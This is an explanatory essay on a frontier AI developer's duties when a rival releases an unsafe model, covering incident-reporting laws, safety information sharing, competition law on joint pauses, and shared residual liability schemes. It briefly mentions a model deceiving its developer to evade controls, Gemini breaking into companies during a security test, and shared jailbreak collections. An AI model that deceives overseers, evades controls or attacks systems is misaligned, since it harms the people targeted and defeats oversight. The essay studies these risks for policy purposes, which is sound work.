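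California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The office must also accept reports from the public, so Birch could report Alder voluntarily. But the law mostly defines an incident as an event that has already hurt someone, or as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. A missing safeguard that nobody has exploited probably wouldn't count.

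New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for a similar report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It also gives companies that build products on someone else's model a right to complain to the EU's AI Office. Birch doesn't use Alder's model, so it has no such right, but it can still write to the office.

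Lawmakers could require developers to report confidentially any strong evidence of a severe flaw in another company's model. Labs might then avoid looking for such flaws, so the law should also require them to contribute to joint testing.

Going public is a bigger step because it can damage Alder even if Birch is wrong. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, shortly after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", though he said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, while admitting that the other leading labs' practices had problems too. An adviser to xAI answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. xAI published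 a safety report in August, and the criticism may have sped this up.

The critics knew that xAI hadn't published a report, but they couldn't tell from outside how much testing it had done. Birch should likewise accuse Alder only of what it can demonstrate.

A rival also has less reason to go public if the people in danger already know. Google notified the companies Gemini had broken into but did not tell the public, because it thought its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had been more open about their own break-ins, and The Irish Times reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by demanding that they pause development. If openness mainly brings that kind of response, other labs will be tempted to stay quiet, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

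### When a warning helps the company that gives it

Birch stands to gain customers by calling Alder's model dangerous, so people have reason to doubt its warning. American developers face this objection when they warn about Chinese open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware, Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, normally fierce competitors, had both been warning US policymakers about these models. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Loke, the researcher who saw "commercial anxiety" in the American companies' calls for a slower pace, also found the timing of those calls "very suspicious".

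It is reasonable to suspect Birch's motives, but that suspicion doesn't show whether the models are dangerous. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous. Birch issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous models but, because it gains from warnings, also for 30% of the safe ones. That makes 18 true warnings and 24 false ones, so only 43% of its warnings are right.

Suppose an independent laboratory repeats Birch's tests. It confirms 90% of the true warnings and 5% of the false ones. More than nine in ten of the confirmed warnings are then true, although Birch's motives haven't changed. The laboratory needs its own access to the model and shouldn't depend on Birch for its income.

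To earn more trust, Birch should run the same test on its own models and publish those results too. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o was more believable because Anthropic also reported that o3 matched or beat its own models, which it had no commercial reason to say. Birch should also disclose how much business it expects to win from Alder, and warn Alder privately before telling anyone else.

If Birch sells only closed models, its request that regulators ban open weights is harder to trust than a request that they require a biological safeguard on every model, including Birch's. The ban might still be justified, since nobody can recall published weights, but someone other than Birch should make that case.

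### Sharing safety methods

Alder may need more than a warning if it doesn't know how to build the safeguard. Suppose Birch could adapt its filter to Alder's model for $2 million and halve the chance of disaster. That would prevent $50 million in expected harm, so the duty to rescue supports offering the filter. Birch can ask Alder to pay, which gives Alder less reason to wait for free safeguards next time. The argument from benefit doesn't require Birch to provide the filter free, because the $60 million it earned from customers who switched never belonged to the public.

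Sharing information about risks can prevent accidents at other labs too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that a developer can revise its safety policy when it hears about a risk another developer has found.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a private channel for its members to share safety information. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, according to the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.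 This rule should stop a member from using another lab's confidential warning in its advertising.

Outsiders can't tell how well the channel works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a campaign group's comparison of AI companies, said details of the agreement's use were unclear. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. It didn't say how many warnings members had sent or describe a specific danger that a warning had ended. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers, which would help because SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs aren't members.

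The Forum's May brief argues that companies will share less information if sharing it triggers a legal duty to report an incident. This is a good reason to keep minor faults and near misses confidential. But if Birch tells Alder privately about a way to grow a pathogen and Alder does nothing, confidentiality shouldn't stop Birch from telling the authorities. Birch should insist on that exception before it joins any confidentiality agreement.

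### Supporting binding rules

Warnings and shared filters won't help if Alder refuses to use them, but a law could require it to. Supporting such a law would be a fairly small burden for Birch, because its competitors would have to meet the same requirements.

According to Askell and colleagues, developers are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little by being careful when others aren't, and gain little by cheating. An enforced rule helps most with the last two conditions. For example, if a company would save $40 million by skipping a safeguard but faces a 50% chance of a $100 million fine, it loses $10 million on average by cheating.

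Birch's duty here is a duty of rescue, and it forms part of Birch's share of a joint effort. Complicity could make the duty stronger. If Birch lobbies against compulsory testing because it wants to skip tests itself, and Alder then releases another untested model, Birch has helped keep that release legal.

Smaller developers have reason to worry about who writes the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, August 2026) reported their objections to unpublished rules that the US government had discussed with the major labs. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, complained about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral also has a commercial interest, but its complaint is hard to answer while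 the rules are secret.

Von Thun, who warned about a "safety cartel", prefers the approach of the EU's AI Act, which imposes legal duties to test models, secure them and report serious incidents. Birch can support such rules without supporting every bill presented as a safety measure. It should publish what it asks lawmakers for, so others can check whether the requests would hurt its competitors more than they help the public.

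### What competitors may agree

Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, even if they do it for safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that judges could consider only the effect on competition, and that the society should take such arguments to Congress.

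A worthwhile joint project can also turn into a cartel. Several detergent makers in Europe worked together on a programme to make washing powder better for the environment, and ended up fixing prices. The European Commission fined Unilever and Procter & Gamble €315 million in 2011.

It is also illegal for rivals to agree to take fewer precautions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Labs that agreed to install only the minimum safeguards would also risk being fined.

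| What the labs do | Likely position under US and EU law |
|---|---|
| Birch delays its own model without consulting anyone | Lawful |
| Labs warn each other about flaws and attacks | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, customers and launch plans |
| Labs write a voluntary safety standard that is open to everyone | Usually lawful if they don't use it to shut out competitors |
| Labs jointly ask lawmakers for strict rules | Generally lawful, even if the rules would hurt a competitor |
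| Labs agree to pause training or delay their releases | Risky without government approval |
| Labs fix prices, divide up customers or agree to limit their safeguards | Illegal in almost all cases |

The Forum says that its information sharing complies with competition law, but that is its own judgement. Its narrow list of topics makes compliance easier, since competitors learn little about prices or launch dates from a description of a jailbreak.

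A joint pause is much harder to defend, because competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to keep new products off the market. Labs could argue that a short pause to fix a specific danger would make their products better for customers. They could also ask the US Department of Justice for its view before pausing. The safest course is for a government to order the pause, or for Congress to exempt it from competition law.

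Birch can't use this risk as an excuse for doing nothing, because it can warn Alder, publish its own safety standards and ask for a law without making any agreement with a competitor.

### Slowing down or helping a competitor

Birch doesn't usually have to delay a safe model because Alder has released an unsafe one. Suppose a three-month delay would cost Birch $200 million in sales. The delay would add no safeguard to Alder's model and might send Birch's customers to Alder. A duty to rescue doesn't require such an expensive step for so little protection. The benefit argument can't require it either, because the delay would cost more than three times what Birch gained. Complicity would be a reason to delay if Birch had cut its own safeguards and so pushed Alder into hurrying, because Birch should then restore those safeguards before releasing anything else.

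A general slowdown is easier to justify. If every lab waited, Birch would lose few customers, and the delay might cost it only $30 million. If the labs used the time to add safeguards, and those at Alder alone prevented $100 million in expected harm, the pause would be worth Birch's share of the cost. Birch should therefore say publicly that it would join a lawful pause if the other leading labs did.

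Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, but that Donald Trump had already rejected limits on AI development, saying he was more worried about losing the US lead over China. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

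Publicly supporting a slowdown requires little of a company until someone sets a date. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, but it was responding to its own models' behaviour. A promise to let in outside evaluators is more useful because others can check whether the company keeps it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to much more than Birch owes Alder. OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One possible trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

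OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI wouldn't oblige it to help a careless one like Alder. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. It doesn't appear to have acted on the promise. If it did, competition authorities would probably want to examine an agreement between two leading labs to stop competing. Duties based on rescue, benefit or complicity wouldn't normally require a lab to stop competing, but OpenAI's public promise gives people a reason to expect it to do so.

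Birch may still have to help Alder directly in an emergency. If someone has started using Alder's model to make a pathogen and Alder's engineers can't stop it, Birch should lend its own engineers that day and settle payment afterwards. The danger would be immediate, as it is for the child in Singer's pond, and preventing an epidemic would matter far more than a few weeks of engineers' time.

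## Making developers pay for each other's failures

Birch may have to warn Alder, join in testing and lend engineers in an emergency, but it doesn't have to compensate the people whom Alder's model injures. A legislature could change that with a law that makes all developers pay when one of them causes a disaster and can't afford to compensate the victims. Victims wouldn't have to prove that Birch was careless, helped Alder or gained from the release. US law already requires this kind of shared payment among nuclear operators and among insurance companies.

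Some proposals for strict liability stop well short of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers liable without proof of fault for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. But it covers only developers in a model's "chain of development". If Alder had built its model on open weights that Birch published, Birch could be liable for five years after publishing them. Otherwise Birch would owe nothing under the bill. Cedar would owe nothing either, because the bill exempts cloud hosts that don't shape the model. If Alder ran out of money, the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

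### Shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a rule that would apply to Birch. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. Victims would first have to win against the responsible developer under ordinary law, so the rule adds payers but doesn't make it easier to prove that Alder was at fault.

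Friedman, who wrote the proposal as a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks developers spend too little on safety because they are racing each other and could never pay for the damage a disaster would cause. Regulators can't easily correct this, because the technology changes faster than their rules do.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky the developer is. Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models, and revenue from AI. He borrows the idea from the agency that insures American bank deposits, which uses financial and risk measures to decide what each bank pays.

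Suppose Alder is richer than in the earlier examples and can pay $40 billion of the $100 billion in damage. If Birch has twice Dogwood's risk score, Birch owes $40 billion of the remaining $60 billion and Dogwood owes $20 billion. Birch pays as much as Alder, the company that released the unsafe model. Cedar, which ran the model and shared the revenue, pays nothing unless the law also counts it as a developer. The law could count real hosts as developers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models.

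### Why competitors would watch each other

Alder's release gives Birch a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $40 billion, an average cost of $40 million. The average cost is $20 million for Dogwood and $40 million for Alder, which would face the same cost without the rule. Alder has some reason to lower its own risk score, because it would then owe less when another company fails, but most of the new pressure on it comes from its competitors.

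Under Friedman's rule, Birch would benefit from spending $2 million to adapt its filter to Alder's model, even if Alder contributed nothing, because halving the chance of disaster would save Birch $20 million on average. Friedman therefore expects developers to create more safety tools and give them away. They now have little reason to do so, because competitors can easily copy such tools and the inventor earns little from them.

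He also expects developers to agree on outside audits and common safety practices, with an exemption from competition law if they need one. They might set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers control. Many of the largest US law firms insure each other this way, although they compete for clients. A developers' mutual could offer basic cover only to companies that met minimum standards, and charge safer companies less.

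The incentive shrinks as the number of payers grows. If 20 equal companies shared the $60 billion, halving the risk would save each of them only $1.5 million, which is less than the filter costs. Each would prefer that another company buy the filter. The companies would need a common body to collect the money, and lawmakers could create one rather than leave it to competitors.

### Keeping the responsible company careful

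A company might take more risks if it expected its competitors to pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other companies pay nothing until the responsible one has paid all it can. Alder would lose its $40 billion first, so it would have at least as much reason to be careful as it has now.

The threshold would also put Alder out of business, and Friedman thinks this could sometimes be a mistake. Alder might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful company might buy its assets and hire its staff. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company can pay, or a decision by a public authority. But if competitors had to pay everything above $10 billion, Alder's average cost would fall from $40 million to $10 million. The law could limit this drop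 by treating the competitors' money as a loan that Alder has to repay.

Friedman points out that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay. His rule would move that cost to companies better placed to notice the danger and pressure Alder.

### If the other developers can't pay

Suppose Birch can raise only $25 billion of the $40 billion it owes. If each developer owes only its own share, the victims lose the other $15 billion. If the law passes the shortfall on to Dogwood, its bill rises from $20 billion to $35 billion. If Dogwood can raise only $30 billion, the victims would still be $5 billion short, one unsafe release would have bankrupted all three companies, and the public would have lost Birch, the most careful of them.

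The disaster could make it harder for Birch and Dogwood to raise the money. Anthropic warned its investors that an accident at any leading lab could damage all the leading labs, and a company whose shares have just collapsed can't easily sell new ones. The largest developers might survive a $40 billion bill, since investors value them at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. But Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and no group of developers could be expected to pay that.

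Developers might also face more than one large claim, and a pool emptied by one disaster would have no money left for the next. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies.

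### If the score measures size instead of risk

Computing power, parameters and revenue indicate a company's size better than they indicate how careful it is. Suppose Birch has kept its biological safeguard and Dogwood has removed one, so Birch's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and Dogwood's has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If their shares were proportional to those risks, Dogwood would owe ten times as much as Birch. Under a score based on size, Birch would owe twice as much as Dogwood because it is twice as big.

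| | Most it can raise | Owes under a score based on size | Owes under a score based on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $25 billion | $40 billion | About $5.5 billion |
| Dogwood | $30 billion | $20 billion | About $54.5 billion |
| Victims receive, if neither covers the other's shortfall | | $45 billion | About $35.5 billion |

The risk-based score is fairer to Birch but leaves the victims with nearly $10 billion less, because the riskier company can't pay its share. Lawmakers can't solve both problems just by changing the formula.

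A score based on size also gives Birch the wrong incentive, because Birch can cut its bill by training smaller models but not by adding safeguards. A discount for passing independent tests would help, although safeguards are hard for outsiders to measure.

### The nuclear operators' pool

The closest existing scheme covers American nuclear power stations. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Including the insurance and a possible 5% surcharge, about $16.3 billion could be available for one accident. An owner with a perfect safety record pays as much per reactor as one with a poor record.

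No accident has been costly enough to trigger the shared payments. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan was far worse. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the NRC, puts the damages above $200 billion. Liability for a similar American accident, with three reactors releasing radiation at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion. If damages exceeded that, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more.

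When a reactor closes, the pool loses its contribution. The United States had 110 reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, so the pool shrank by about a seventh in 24 years. A pool of leading AI developers would have only a handful of members, so a single bankruptcy could shrink it by more than that.

Price-Anderson has several protections against payers failing in turn. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full $158 million would take more than six years. The NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* also requires them to show every year that they could pay, for example with a bank letter of credit. If an owner still doesn't pay, the NRC pays and then recovers the money from the owner, under a rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*. AI developers could accept similar terms, but spreading out the payments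 could make victims wait for years.

### Insurance guaranty funds

Friedman modelled his rule on the guaranty funds that pay customers' claims when an insurer goes bankrupt. Every US state has one, according to *Guaranty Associations and Funds* by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. The funds typically collect the money from the surviving insurers after a failure. They paid $17 billion on 200 insolvencies between 1969 and 2006, the president of their national association said in Insurance Journal's *They're involved with policyholders every day yet too few people know how* (2006).

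States limit what a fund can charge an insurer in a year. The NAIC's *Property and Casualty Guaranty Association Laws* (2024) lists a limit of 1% of premiums in one state and 2% in another. American property and casualty insurers wrote $976.8 billion in net premiums in 2025, according to the NAIC's *2025 Annual Property and Casualty and Title Insurance Industries Analysis Report*. Even a 2% charge on all those premiums would raise less than $20 billion a year, and some kinds of premium are exempt. If Birch had revenue of $50 billion a year and its charge were limited to 2% of that, it would need 40 years to pay its $40 billion.

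In the same two states, insurers can deduct the whole charge from their taxes over about five years. The surviving insurers therefore lend most of the money, and taxpayers bear the cost. An AI version of this arrangement would give Birch much less reason to care what Alder does.

Guaranty funds also provide evidence on moral hazard. Mayers, Lee and Smith found in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* that insurers' investments became riskier after states passed guaranty fund laws, though the increase was statistically significant only for insurers with shareholders, not for mutuals. Bohn and Hall found that failed insurers' premiums had grown excessively in the years before failure. Customers have less reason to check whether an insurer is sound if a fund will pay their claims, so a weak insurer can keep raising money by selling more policies.

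These funds pay out only after an insurer fails, so an exhaustion threshold evidently doesn't eliminate moral hazard. The problem may be smaller for AI, because people who might catch an engineered disease never chose Alder, so a fund for victims can't make them choose less carefully. Friedman would also charge riskier companies more, and Bohn and Hall cite earlier work suggesting that such charges can reduce the perverse incentive.

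### Market-share liability

Courts have sometimes made companies pay for injuries they may not have caused. From the 1940s until 1971, about 200 companies made DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It later caused cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. Judith Sindell, who had developed a tumour, couldn't find out which company had made the pills her mother took.

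In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the Supreme Court of California let Judith Sindell sue a group of companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug DES, which her mother had taken while pregnant with her. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took.

Market share was a reasonable measure of risk because the companies used the same formula. A company with 10% of sales had probably caused about 10% of the injuries, so over many lawsuits it would pay for roughly the harm it had done. AI models aren't interchangeable, and a popular model with good safeguards may cause less harm than an obscure one without them. Birch would also escape liability under the California rule, because everyone knows that the attacker used Alder's model.

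New York's highest court went further in Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly, a DES case from 1989. It held that each company should pay for the overall risk it had created by selling the drug for use in pregnancy, even if it could prove that it hadn't made a particular woman's pills. This holding is closer to Friedman's rule, but the DES companies had all sold the same dangerous product. The ruling might support charging Dogwood, which removed the same kind of safeguard that Alder left out, but it gives little support for charging Birch.

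### Whether competitors really police each other

The nuclear industry offers the most encouraging evidence that companies can make each other safer. Joseph Rees studied it through interviews and documents in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they feared another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other operators, grade every plant. The chief executives hear the results in front of their peers, which embarrasses those whose plants did badly.

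Rees concluded that the institute had greatly improved safety, but with the regulator's help. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. In Rees's account, managers took their peers seriously partly because the NRC could step in if they didn't.

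His study covers one industry without a comparison group, so it can't separate the institute's effect from that of stricter regulation. It also gives only limited support to shared liability. Congress had provided for the shared payments in 1975, but the operators didn't found the institute until after the accident in 1979. At the time, an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, which may have been too little to change owners' behaviour.

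The chemical industry did worse. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical trade association later introduced Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic emissions from thousands of plants between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with non-members, allowing for each plant's size, line of business and the toxicity of its emissions.

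Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to take part. After the programme started, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The association had no outside inspectors at the time and didn't expel companies that ignored the codes, so a heavy polluter could benefit from the programme's reputation without cleaning up. Companies weren't randomly assigned to the programme, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. But it suggests that a shared reputation isn't enough to make companies police each other.

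AI developers would need powers more like the nuclear institute's. They should be able to inspect each other's models, the resulting grades should affect what each company pays, and a regulator should be able to stop a release. Without such powers, Birch could owe $40 billion because of a company it had no way to influence.

### What could justify charging a careful company

The beneficiary pays principle can't justify Birch's $40 billion bill, because Birch gained at most $60 million from Alder's release. A broader argument is that all developers profit from being allowed to build a dangerous technology without fully insuring the public. Nuclear operators accept a similar bargain, but Congress limits their liability. Friedman's rule would make developers cover everything that Alder couldn't. Chip makers, cloud hosts and customers also profit from AI, so the broader argument would spread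 the bill more widely than he does.

Birch can also bear the loss more easily than someone who has lost their health and their job. But so can an oil company, and a government can spread the cost over more people than any industry can. Capacity to pay is therefore a better argument for a public fund than for charging other developers.

A third possibility is to treat the rule as insurance. Any developer might have a disaster, so they might all agree in advance to share the cost. But the rule gives Alder little protection, because the other developers pay only once Alder has lost everything. It insures the public at the developers' expense.

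Insurance also works best when accidents are independent. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make companies pay for all physical injuries from their AI systems regardless of fault, partly because he considers the remaining risks idiosyncratic and insurable. Self-driving car crashes may fit that description, but an epidemic injures many people at once and could reduce the value of every company in the pool.

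Deterrence is the strongest reason to charge developers in particular. Birch's testers can recognise when Alder's model lacks a safeguard and help to install it, which an oil company can't do. The argument applies even if Birch has done nothing wrong, as long as it has some influence over Alder.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that lawsuits are an inadequate way to control advanced AI and in some respects make things worse. He wants governments or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks in advance. That is a good reason not to rely on shared liability alone, and Friedman designed his rule to work alongside other regulation.

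### The fairness objection

Suppose Birch had tested Alder's model, warned Alder and the authorities, and offered its filter, but Alder had refused to change anything. Birch would still owe $40 billion. It seems unfair to charge a company for a wrong that it didn't commit or assist and had tried to stop. An employer may also have to pay for an employee's carelessness without being at fault, but an employer can give the employee orders, and Birch can't give orders to Alder.

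Supporters of the rule can reply that the victims would otherwise bear the loss, and they had even less control over Alder than Birch did. This isn't enough by itself because, as Couto said of a similar argument, it would equally justify charging the whole public. The reply is more persuasive if Birch knew about the rule when it chose to enter a dangerous business, could raise its prices to cover the cost, and had a real chance to reduce the danger. Birch would then be paying as a condition of being in that business, not as punishment for what Alder did.

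That justifies charging Birch a limited amount. Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by charging each developer for its own risk in advance. Alder's release creates $60 million in expected harm beyond what Alder could pay, so Alder should pay a premium of about $60 million before the release. A similar company with a tenth of the risk would pay $6 million.

Such premiums would build up too slowly to cover an early disaster, so developers would still have to promise to pay more after one happened. Limiting these extra payments to $5 billion per developer would make bankruptcies less likely, and companies that had passed inspections or reported the danger could pay less. But if Alder paid its $40 billion and Birch and Dogwood each paid the full $5 billion, taxpayers or the victims would bear most of the remaining $50 billion.
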